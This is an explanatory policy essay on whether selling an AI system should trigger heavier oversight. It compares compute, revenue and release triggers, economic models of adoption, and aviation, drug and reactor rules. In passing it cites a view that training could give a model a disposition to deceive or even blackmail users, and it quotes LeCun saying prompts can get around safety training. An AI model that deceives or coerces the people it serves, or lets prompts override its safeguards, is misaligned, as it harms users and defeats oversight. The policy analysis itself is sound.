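# Should commercialization trigger heavier oversight of AI systems?

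## What a trigger does and what counts as commercialization

Governments and AI companies attach safety duties to only some AI systems. These duties may require a developer to publish a safety plan, test a model for dangerous abilities or report accidents. The fact or event that brings a duty into force is its *trigger*. Lawmakers could make commercialization the trigger, so that oversight grows heavier when a developer starts selling a system or turns an experiment into a product. They could also choose a trigger unrelated to money, such as the amount of computation used to build the system.

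The argument mostly concerns *foundation models*, which are trained on very broad data and can serve many purposes, from drafting letters to writing software. ChatGPT and Claude both run on foundation models. Training adjusts billions of numbers called the model's *weights*, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or an app. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*.

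### Trigger, party and duty

An oversight rule has a trigger, a party it covers, and a duty that party then owes. Under California's SB 53, for example, developers of very large models owe certain disclosures, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million owe more, as FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains. The dataset behind *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides AI law similarly, with separate fields for who bears an obligation, how binding it is, and which metric a threshold uses.

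A rule's trigger and the duty it activates can vary independently. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a statute could apply once a company trains a single large model and then regulate the whole company, including how it guards algorithmic secrets and vets new staff. Similarly, a first sale could activate a duty to handle customer complaints or a duty to secure the next training run against thieves. A proposal that commercialization should trigger heavier oversight is therefore incomplete until it specifies the duty.

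Existing frameworks agree more on which duties to impose than on what should trigger them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state, federal and international approaches to the most capable models. These approaches agree on transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and nearly all add security measures, but they differ on what to govern.

Lawmakers also have to decide whom the trigger covers, because the company that sells an AI product is often not the company that trained the model. A startup can download an open-weight model, train it further on legal texts and sell the result to law firms. If the first sale is the trigger, the duty could fall on the startup, which knows its customers but may know little about how the original model was made, or on the original developer, which knows the model but has sold nothing. In *Mapping AI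 Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count seven groups of actors that a law could target, from chip makers to end users, and advise lawmakers to look for the one best placed to prevent the harm in question.

"Heavier oversight" is just as elastic. It can mean any of these:

- *Disclosure*: the developer publishes information, or gives it to a regulator.
- *Testing*: the developer measures what the model can do, usually before release.
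- *Audit*: an outsider checks the developer's safety practices.
- *Licensing*: the developer may not proceed until a regulator approves.
- *Incident reporting*: the developer notifies someone after things go wrong.
- *Liability*: the developer pays for harm that it caused.

The burdens a trigger imposes can vary widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan put transparency at the light end of the range and nuclear regulation, with its site-specific operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff, at the heavy end. A duty to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board falls somewhere between the two. People who agree that the first sale should be the trigger may therefore still disagree about whether it should require disclosure or a licence.

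The duties also work at different times. Curl and Rozenshtein classify licensing and pre-release testing as preventive, and incident reporting as responsive. Liability is both, since courts award compensation after the harm, and the prospect of paying it encourages care beforehand. Prevention is more valuable when the harm can't be undone, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses.

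### Thresholds, and oversight without one

Many triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a state working group, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. Thresholds are common in other areas of law. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes AI thresholds as an established regulatory pattern across advanced economies.

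A trigger need not involve a number, though. A first sale either has happened or has not.

Governments can also intervene without a stated trigger. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) on "unspecified criteria". A developer in that position cannot predict whether officials will intervene against its next model, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike, but even a crude trigger would solve both problems.

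### Four events called commercialization

People use "commercialization" for at least four different events.

1. *Charging*. Somebody pays to use the system. One customer is enough.
2. *Revenue*. Income passes a set level. The law may count income from the system alone or, as in SB 53, the income of the whole company.
3. *Supply*. The developer makes the system available to the public as part of its business, whether or not anyone pays. The EU's market test is of this type.
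4. *Release label*. The developer stops calling the system a research preview, meaning an early and experimental version, and declares it generally available, meaning finished and supported.

Supplying a model to the public, charging for it, declaring general availability, and passing a revenue threshold have no fixed order, and some may never happen. Suppose a large advertising company releases a free chatbot labeled a preview. The company's revenue passed every plausible threshold years earlier. It may start charging while the chatbot is still labeled a preview, and it may never remove the label. A small laboratory that builds a model for one bank under a $600 million contract charges and earns revenue almost at once, but never supplies the public. A university spin-off that publishes a polished, fully supported model for free download has supplied the public and declared general availability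 without charging or earning revenue.

Arguments for a commercial trigger often slide between these events. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, two members of the venture-capital firm defend revenue as the best dividing line between startups and large companies. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner there, says regulation usually makes most sense "when there's actually a product that hits the market". But that describes supply. A free product can reach a hundred million people and earn nothing, while the bank's model earns a fortune and never reaches the market in any ordinary sense. (The firm invests in AI startups, so it has a stake in where the line falls.)

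More fundamentally, it is unclear what revenue measures. The California working group treats it as a fact about the company, like headcount, which suits a law meant to spare small businesses. a16z treats it as a sign of real-world use and impact. Both readings are defensible, but they lead to different rules. A law should count all of a company's income if revenue stands for the ability to pay for compliance, but income from search advertising or cloud storage is irrelevant if revenue stands for the AI system's reach.

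### One developer's timeline

Consider an imaginary developer, Harrow, that builds a single foundation model.

| Stage | Month | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–4 | Harrow trains the model with 2 × 10^26 operations. |
| Internal use | 5 | Harrow's own engineers use it to write code and run experiments. Nobody outside has access. |
| Outside testing | 8 | A few invited experts and partner companies try it under contract, without paying. |
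| Free preview | 10 | Anyone can open an account. The website calls the system a research preview. |
| Paid subscription | 14 | Harrow charges $20 a month for fuller access. |
| Large revenue | 29 | Harrow's income reaches a rate of $500 million a year. |

*Training operations* are the arithmetic steps, such as multiplications, that computers perform while training a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. Harrow has newer chips and more of them, so it needs two months to reach 10^26 and four months for the whole run.

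When the free preview opens, Harrow also publishes a *model card*, a document that describes the model's purpose, how the developer tested it and its known faults. Cards range from a page to book length.

There is a precedent for reaching large revenue fifteen months after the first subscription. According to a16z, a company with few employees reached a yearly revenue rate of $500 million after about fifteen months.

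The table has no row for general availability because Harrow can declare it at any time after the preview opens, or never. Harrow could instead have published the weights at month 10. It might then never have charged anyone, and it could not have taken the model back after the first download. On either path, internal use, outside testing and the free preview all come before anybody pays.

### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and five tests

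Nearly every trigger is a proxy. Lawmakers care about harm, but they cannot observe it in advance, so they pick something observable that tends to go with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how such rules go wrong, borrows two terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is *over-inclusive* when it covers cases its purpose gives no reason to cover, and *under-inclusive* when it misses cases its purpose gives reason to cover. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park is over-inclusive if its only purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, because it also bans electric cars. It is under-inclusive if its purpose is to stop loud music, because people can carry speakers in by hand.

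A trigger based on charging would cover two students who sell a weak homework helper for a dollar, but miss a free model that gives competent help with cyberattacks. It could still be useful despite those errors. A speed limit of 55 also catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it works better than a sign reading "drive safely" because drivers and police can both tell what it requires. A trigger should be judged by how poorly it fits the risk and what lawmakers gain from using it.

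Five tests help to assess a trigger: how closely it tracks risk, whether it applies before harm occurs, whether people can measure it, whether the party it covers can bear the duty it imposes, and how easily a company can avoid it. Heim and Koessler used a similar list to judge the number of operations used in training as a trigger.

Triggers track risk to different degrees, and each proxy a trigger relies on makes it less accurate. More training operations tend to mean fewer prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these correlations is perfect, which makes the number of training operations a very crude guide to risk. A commercial trigger also relies on imperfect correlations, between payment and use and between use and harm.

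The timing of a trigger limits which duties it can impose. A developer can estimate training operations before training begins, but it learns test results only once the model exists and wider effects only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that nobody can expect a developer to have followed rules about its training data if it learns only after release that they applied. A revenue trigger has the same problem. When Harrow's income passes $500 million in month 29, a duty to test the model before release comes nineteen months too late for that model, though it could still apply to the next one.

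Regulators, as well as the company, need to be able to tell whether a trigger has been met. The same California study cites experience in New York, where a law let companies decide whether an AI rule covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), criteria based on what a system does target the right cases but depend on self-reports that regulators cannot easily verify, while mechanical thresholds are verifiable but more likely to cover the wrong cases. Revenue is relatively easy to verify because companies already keep accounts. "Generally available" is hard to verify unless a law defines it, because developers otherwise decide when the term applies.

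Whether a company can bear a duty depends on what the duty requires. Appenzeller describes AI startups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, for whom writing an impact report would be a major undertaking. Publishing an existing safety plan would take them much less work. But this test can conflict with the first one, because a seven-person company with enough computing power can build a dangerous model, and exempting it may harm everyone else.

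Once rules take effect, they most often fail because people find ways around them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty barred its parties from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it could strike from space without breaking the treaty's wording. Staying within that wording did not make the missile any less useful. Any trigger should therefore be checked for what a company gives up by staying under it. A developer that cuts training operations generally ends up with a less capable model, at least with a given training method, while one that keeps the word "preview" on its website gives up almost nothing.

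A trigger that does poorly on one test may still be good enough for a light requirement. Heim and Koessler propose using cruder proxies for light, provisional requirements and better proxies for burdensome, definitive ones. A rough trigger could require Harrow to notify a regulator and assess its model's risks. The results of that assessment, rather than the trigger, would determine which safeguards Harrow must adopt.

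## Why payment might call for more oversight, and why it might not

Charging for a model does not change it. When Harrow introduces its subscription in month 14, customers get the same system that anyone could use for free in month 13. A payment trigger is therefore useful only if payment tends to accompany something else that matters, such as a motive to cut corners, customers who depend on the product, wider exposure, or income to spend on compliance. Another argument for the trigger is that scientists can experiment freely if duties don't apply until they have a product.

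### What comes with payment

A developer that earns money from a release has a reason to release early and keep quiet about faults, because it collects the revenue while strangers bear much of the harm. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*, and it is a good reason to regulate. But it supports a trigger at the first sale only if the motive begins then, and the motive usually begins earlier. By month 4, Harrow has spent heavily on training and needs to earn the money back. It opens the free preview to win users before its competitors do. If its engineers find a serious fault in month 10, Harrow is about as tempted to hide it then as it will be once people pay.

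Payment can make a developer more careful. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model in which people who expect an AI system to harm them pay less for it, so the developer loses income. This works only when the harm falls on buyers and they expect it. People who rely on a chatbot to save effort may overlook how the habit affects their memory. The price gives no protection when the harm falls on others, since a criminal would pay more for a model that is better at breaking into computers.

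Customers also rely on what they buy. A law firm that pays for a contract-reading system reorganises its work around it but cannot inspect the underlying model. Payment would be a decent sign of reliance if paying users depended on AI far more than other people do, but people rely on free products too. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, told a United Nations event in 2026 that people now take their questions to an AI assistant instead of a library, according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worry that secondary schools may be unable to give up ChatGPT once they adopt it, even if it turns out to harm learning. That concern applies whether or not the schools pay. Reliance is a better reason for duties to customers, such as honest descriptions and notice before a product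 disappears, than for duties to protect cyberattack victims, who never bought the product.

A first sale widens access to an AI system if the developer has no free version, because the first customers are then the first outsiders to use it. Otherwise, charging tends to limit access. Meta has given model weights away. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, LeCun, who then worked at Meta, said the company trains its models to avoid toxic answers, attacks them to look for weaknesses, and forbids dangerous uses in the licence. He conceded that "there is a limit to how well that works", since users can write prompts that get around the training. Anyone may download such a model, but a trigger based on charging would never apply to its release.

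The argument that income pays for compliance assumes that money arrives with sales, but AI companies often raise it sooner. Appenzeller, the investor at a16z, describes small groups of doctoral students who raise more than $100 million, and startups that spend $100 million on training within their first year. A company that can pay for that much computing can pay someone to write a safety plan, even if it has no customers. Income is still a reasonable guide to who can afford an expensive duty, although a company with $500 million in revenue and few employees may not yet have a lawyer.

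### Regulating products and leaving research alone

Many opponents of early regulation share Appenzeller's view that regulation should begin only once there is a product. "Don't regulate the scientists and researchers," he says. In this view, AI should be treated like databases and web servers, which programmers may build as they like, while the law applies to people who use them to run illegal websites. His colleague Matt Perault adds that rules against harmful use need no exemption for small companies, which should obey consumer-protection law like everyone else.

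The investors would benefit, because their startups often spend much of the money they raise on computing for training, and a rule that applies only once a product reaches the market would spare them compliance costs while they train. But some scientists also support the position. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told the news agency AFP that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). He was blunter by October 2023, when PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* quoted him calling the regulation of AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive" and accusing its advocates of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. He has also argued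 that AI tools will have to meet existing rules in the industries that use them, citing pharmaceuticals as the model, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*.

LeCun had a personal interest in the question, since he worked for Meta until 2025 and has since started another AI company. But he did not reject every duty for developers. In the *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he told a US Senate committee on Meta's behalf that the company would welcome working with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for how developers attack their own models to find faults.

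This position gives only limited support to a payment trigger. A rule about use applies to fraudsters whether their account is free or paid, and a rule about products would already cover Harrow's free preview. Someone could accept everything Appenzeller and LeCun say about research and still disagree that duties should begin with the first payment.

Delaying heavier oversight until there is a product makes sense only if research is fairly harmless and people can tell it apart from a product. Appenzeller argues that research is fairly harmless because models only play back what people have already put on the internet. LeCun told the UN audience that the dangers are "very widely overstated", and compared limits on access to a fifteenth-century ban on printing presses. But in the same speech he acknowledged that AI systems can invent new things in coding and mathematics. Cyberattacks require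 coding, so his exception covers one of the dangers that worry people most.

The second condition is also doubtful. The new terms that OpenAI (2025) announced with Microsoft, its largest corporate investor, defined research to include "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Under a definition like that, a model could do a company's work every day and still count as research.

### Danger without a customer

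The opposing view is that danger comes from what a system can do, whoever pays for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous tendencies, such as a disposition to deceive people, would form during training. Users could rarely detect such a tendency, let alone correct it. It makes little sense to make users responsible for preventing a system that might blackmail them from doing so. Some dangers also don't depend on a system's release, such as a foreign government stealing a secret training method.

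Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute the claim that rules about use hinder innovation less. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans or other services. A social media algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement, so an employer that posted a vacancy online might have had to complete an assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies that spend heavily on AI research, for instance more than $1 billion a year. That trigger also depends on money, but on what a developer spends, so it can apply before there is a product.

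The view also has a weakness, because a capable model can't harm anyone if nobody has access to it. Harm depends on both capability and access, so a good trigger for oversight would have to respond to both, and payment doesn't closely track either.

### Two economic models of timing

Economists have studied the related question of how fast society should adopt a technology whose harms it does not yet understand. The two main models differ on how people learn of the harms, and neither includes payment as a source of danger.

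Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch when

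*extra output now > chance that the disaster strikes now × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck*

The left side grows as the technology improves, and the first factor on the right side shrinks as years pass without incident. Sectors with little potential for damage therefore switch first, and more dangerous sectors switch later. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after twenty years on average. They also assume a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After twenty years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls from 20% to about 8%. The rule keeps every sector on the old technology for roughly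 eighteen years, and full adoption takes about forty. If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, the first sectors switch after about nine years, but the last ones switch only after almost sixty.

The wait is longer in this model, even though a better technology would seem worth having sooner, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth speeds up adoption.

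Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early, because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first: AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax on use that differs by sector. If regulators cannot manage that, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Both policies depend on where the technology is used, so a free system in a hospital would count as much as a paid one. This supports basing the trigger for heavier oversight on the sector and scale of use rather than on the first sale.

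Acemoglu and Lensman make the important simplifying assumption that society learns as time passes, however many sectors have switched. They acknowledge that if early use taught people about the dangers, it might be good for a few sectors to experiment.

Guerreiro and colleagues model how using an AI system can reveal its harms. The model has one developer, many households and two periods. Each additional user causes some harm to every household, for example by adding to political polarisation. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or run a *beta test* with a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system.

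Suppose there are a million households, a buyer values the system at $100, and each additional user causes every household an expected harm of $0.0002. One sale then creates a benefit of $100 and a total expected harm of $200. The developer bears at most one household's share of that harm, $0.0002, so it sells. The price doesn't change the net loss of $100, because it only moves money from the buyer to the developer.

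Making developers pay for the harm their systems cause seems like the natural remedy. In an early version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, but that compulsory testing combined with liability for harm came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

The 2026 version assumes that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the regulator is, and that the regulator cannot observe what they believe. Liability then deters too little, because optimistic developers expect to pay little in damages. A tax set in advance could correct for this, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it applies to every developer, whatever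 they believe. So when uncertainty is high, the regulator should limit the number of users in the first release, look at the results, and then approve a full release or order a withdrawal. Liability still works well where developers know much more than the regulator and both largely agree about the risks.

This supports triggering heavier oversight when a system is released at scale. The beta testers in the model buy licences, so sales begin during the experiment, and imposing heavy duties at the first sale would burden the stage that produces information about the system's risks. The hard decision comes later, when the developer wants to extend access from a limited group to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues cite an example from April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos to learn about its risks before offering it more widely.

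A beta test helps, however, only if it reveals the harm and can be reversed. A few thousand well-meaning customers may expose bad advice and bugs without showing what one skilled attacker could do. When a release can't be undone, as when a developer publishes its model's weights, the two-stage policy becomes a single decision at the outset to allow or forbid the release.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) also conclude in favor of limits on quantity. They look for rules that perform well however companies learn about a technology, and find that a fixed tax combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee. If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the quota as it learns.

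### Profit as a measure of capability

OpenAI and Microsoft once reportedly used profit as the test of whether an AI system had reached human level. OpenAI's charter defines *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For years, the companies' agreement was that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The charter's definition is too vague to settle a dispute over rights worth billions. In December 2024, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion.

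A number makes some sense in that setting, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it, and a $100 billion profit is hard to dispute. But profit also depends on prices, costs and competitors. A developer that gives away a very capable model earns nothing from it, while a large company can earn $100 billion from advertising. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. A safety duty with the same trigger would not have applied for years, even as the models improved. And if the test was whether systems were *able* to generate the profits, somebody still had to forecast them, which removes much of the certainty the number was supposed to provide.

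Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). New terms agreed with Microsoft that month required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. OpenAI published no new definition with the announcement, and the companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition was unchanged, so outsiders cannot tell whether the $100 billion figure still applies. The October terms also set limits on computing power for any attempt by Microsoft to build AGI itself using OpenAI's technology.

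The panel's role did not last long. Under the April 2026 terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause. Calendar dates are easy to verify and suit a contract about money, but they would make a poor safety trigger because they don't measure what OpenAI's models can do.

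## Industries where charging changes the rules

Profit was a poor measure of what OpenAI's models could do, but governments have long used payment to trigger safety rules in other industries. In the United States, a private pilot may take friends along but not fly them for hire, and a company testing an unapproved drug on patients may not profit from it. A research reactor needs a commercial licence once enough of its budget goes to producing things for sale. California requires robotaxi companies to get separate permission to charge fares.

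### Flying for compensation or hire

In the United States, a private pilot certificate requires enough training to fly for one's own purposes, and a commercial certificate requires more. Under the federal regulation *Private pilot privileges and limitations* (eCFR), a private pilot may not command an aircraft that carries people or property "for compensation or hire", and may not take pay for commanding one that carries neither. There are a few exceptions, such as charity flights.

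The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, explained why charging changes the rules in its guidance for private pilots, *Sharing Aircraft Operating Expenses in Accordance with 14 CFR § 61.113(c)* (2020). When money changes hands, it wrote, "the public expects, and the FAA demands, a higher level of safety".

Charging for flights can add two requirements. The pilot needs a commercial or airline certificate, and a business that offers flights to the public usually needs an operating certificate, which comes with stricter rules for each flight. A professional pilot who buys a plane and sells seats without an operating certificate is still breaking the law.

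The FAA defines compensation as anything of value that depends on the pilot making the flight, even if nobody is paid or makes a profit. Flying hours can count, because pilots need them to advance, and so can goodwill that the pilot expects to lead to business later. Harrow's free preview would probably count as compensated under this definition, since Harrow opens it to win future subscribers.

Private pilots may still share the costs of fuel, oil, airport expenditures and rental fees with their passengers, but not other costs such as insurance, maintenance or oxygen. If a pilot and three friends rent a plane for $480 and spend $320 on fuel and landing fees, the pilot must pay at least a quarter of the $800, so the friends may contribute up to $600 between them.

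The pilot also needs a personal reason to make the trip. The FAA's guidance gives some examples:

- A pilot with nothing else to do flies a friend to another city to collect a new car. They may not share costs, because the pilot has no business there.
- A pilot flies to a wedding on Long Island and takes passengers who are going to a basketball game there. They may share costs.
- A pilot in a running club needs two trips to get seven members to a race in a four-seat plane. The first group may share costs, but the second may not, because the pilot has already reached the race.

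The second group of runners flies in the same plane with the same pilot, so their flight is about as safe as the first group's. The FAA distinguishes a shared trip from a taxi service by the pilot's reason for flying. This rule is harder to apply than a simple ban on payment because someone has to establish why the pilot flew.

### Flytenow and the offer to strangers

In early 2014, Flytenow launched a website where private pilots posted their planned flights and members paid a share of the costs. Pilots chose the route and time, and could turn down any member. The FAA told the company that its pilots would be acting as common carriers, meaning businesses that offer transport to the public. They would therefore need the certificates that airlines and charter companies hold, a position Flytenow challenged in court.

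In *Flytenow, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Pillard (2015), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Flytenow's argument that sharing costs is not compensation. Shared costs are still compensation, but of a kind that the cost-sharing exception permits. Flytenow also argued that its pilots were not offering flights to the public because only members could search the site, but anyone could become a member by filling out a form. Pilots who invite a limited group, for example by emailing friends, may still share costs.

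The court thought the distinction made sense because a stranger who finds a flight online may assume that the pilot is as experienced as a professional, while friends are more likely to know whom they are flying with. Cost-sharing alone therefore did not trigger the stricter rules, which applied only if pilots both received something of value and offered flights to the public.

Critics still object to the result. Heritage Foundation's *Sharing the Skies* argues for liberalising flight-sharing, and notes that courts do not usually defer to agencies on terms from judge-made law, such as "common carrier". Pillard never decided whether the FAA's definition departed from that law, because Flytenow raised the point too late. ABA Journal's *Flight-sharing company Flytenow's appeal rejected by Supreme Court* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reason. The litigation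 settled what the FAA's rules mean but produced no evidence on whether cost-sharing flights with strangers are more dangerous.

### Experimental aircraft

The FAA issues experimental certificates to aircraft that have not met the usual design standards, for purposes such as testing new designs. For years, a broad rule prohibited carrying "persons or property for compensation or hire" in these aircraft. The current rule, reproduced in *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates* by the flight-training company Angle of Attack, instead lists the kinds of paid operation it still prohibits, including any that require an airline's or commercial operator's certificate.

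Experimental aircraft face other limits even when nobody pays. The aircraft must stay inside an assigned area until someone has shown that it is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics. It generally may not fly over densely populated places, and the pilot must tell everyone on board that it is experimental.

The hard case was whether paid flying lessons count as carrying people for hire. FAA's *Public Aircraft Logging of Flight Time* (2024) describes a dispute with the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which argued that instructors teach students and don't carry them for hire. The FAA disagreed, and a federal court had sided with it in a 2021 case about Warbird Adventures. The court reasoned that a student is a person who pays and is carried in the aircraft.

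That reading was literally correct but impractical, because people who own unusual aircraft need to learn to fly them. Congress stepped in, and the FAA now allows paid lessons in experimental aircraft without special permission if the instructor does not also supply the aircraft, nobody advertises it for lessons, and nobody charges more for its use than the cost of owning, operating and maintaining it. Anyone who wants to give paid lessons outside those conditions must apply for a letter of permission. As with Flytenow, the deciding factor is the combination of payment and a public offer.

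### Charging patients for unproven treatments

American medical rules separate permission to experiment from permission to charge. Under eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, a company must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for it to take effect before testing an unapproved drug on its first volunteer, even if the drug is free. Early trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, and late ones up to several thousand.

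The company may not sell the drug commercially, test-market it or promote it as safe or effective while trials continue. It also may not prolong the trials once it seems to have enough data to apply for approval. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from calling a finished product a research preview indefinitely.

A company may charge trial participants only with the FDA's written permission. It has to show that:

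1. the drug might offer a significant advantage over existing treatments;
2. the trial would produce data essential for approving the drug or changing its label;
3. the trial could not go ahead without charging, because the drug is extraordinarily expensive for that company to supply.

The price may cover only direct costs, such as ingredients and shipping, and an independent accountant has to approve the calculation.

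The FDA's *Charging for Investigational Drugs Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2009) treats supplying the drug as a normal cost of development, which the company should ordinarily pay. The agency also worries that if many patients can buy an unapproved drug as treatment outside the main trials, too few may enrol in the trials that would show whether it works. Permission to charge for this kind of access normally lasts a year, so that the FDA can check that the company is still working towards approval.

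The FAA thinks paying customers deserve more protection, whereas the FDA worries that a company earning income from an unproven drug will have less reason to prove it. The FDA's argument fits AI fairly well, since a developer with a profitable preview has little commercial reason to finish testing it.

The rule for medical devices is looser. According to FindLaw's *Prohibition of promotion and other practices*, the price of an experimental device may cover the costs of research and development as well as manufacture and handling. Suppose a company spends $50 million on development, treats 500 patients, and pays $2,000 per patient to make and deliver the treatment. It may charge each trial participant up to $2,000 if the treatment is a drug, but up to $102,000 if it is a device, because each patient's share of the development cost is $100,000. The FDA used the looser formula for drugs too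 until 2009. A "no profit" rule can therefore allow very different prices. AI models cost so much to develop that a limit that included development costs might never restrict what a company charges.

### "Safe before sale"

The medical model appealed to people who wanted a regulator to check AI systems before the public got them. The best-known detailed version was *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. It proposed that developers of foundation models should have to demonstrate safety to a regulator before release, as drug companies do, and that scrutiny should continue afterwards. Despite the paper's title, these requirements did not depend on a sale. Developers would also have to notify the regulator of large training runs, which would have brought Harrow under supervision at the start of its timeline.

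AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?* raises the main difficulty, which is that the FDA's approach is much harder to apply to a foundation model than to a particular application built on it, where a regulator can check whether the product is safe and works. A drug company proposes a specific use, dose and group of patients, and the trial measures whether those patients get better. Harrow's model has no single purpose, so a regulator would have no obvious equivalent to measure.

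The comparison is still useful on timing. The FDA's most important trigger for oversight is the first human exposure, and its limits on charging supplement that. A proposal that copied only the rules about sales would leave out the protections for volunteers.

### Commercial and research reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 licenses commercial reactors under section 103 and reactors used in medicine and research under section 104. Section 104 directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to impose only the minimum regulation on research reactors compatible with public safety and national security, so that research can be widespread and diverse. Section 103 contains no such instruction. The Act has also long required a public hearing before the construction of a commercial reactor, even if nobody asks for one, while most small research reactors are exempt.

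Many research reactors sell something, such as radioactive isotopes for hospitals, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed a way to classify mixed uses. It traditionally counted a reactor as commercial if more than 50% of the yearly cost of owning and operating it went to producing goods or energy for sale, or to selling services other than research, education and training. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act relaxed this test in January 2019. A reactor can now keep a research licence if no more than 75% of those costs go to such sales and no more than 50% go to selling energy.

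An imaginary reactor costs $10 million a year to own and run. The table shows three ways its operator could divide the budget.

| | Budget A | Budget B | Budget C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Isotopes for sale | $3.5 million | $0.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Electricity for sale | $2.5 million | $5.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Share of costs for all sales | 60% | 60% | 80% |
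| Share of costs for energy sales | 25% | 55% | 25% |
| Licence under the old test | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial |
| Licence since 2019 | Research | Commercial | Commercial |

Budget A would have needed a commercial licence before 2019 but does not need one now. Budget B does need one because it exceeds the limit on energy sales, and budget C because it exceeds the limit on all sales. The reactor could contain the same fuel in each case, and an accident could be equally bad.

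The test measures costs, so revenue makes no difference. If the isotopes in budget A sold for $20 million, the reactor would still qualify for a research licence. This prevents a sudden rise in isotope prices from changing the reactor's legal status, but it also requires the operator to divide shared costs. The same day of operation can produce isotopes and supply neutrons for an experiment, and there is no single correct way to split the fuel bill between them.

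A similar test would work badly for AI developers because they spend so much on research. If Harrow spent $700 million a year on training new models and $200 million on serving customers, only 22% of its costs would be commercial, so it would count as a research organisation however many people paid for its chatbot.

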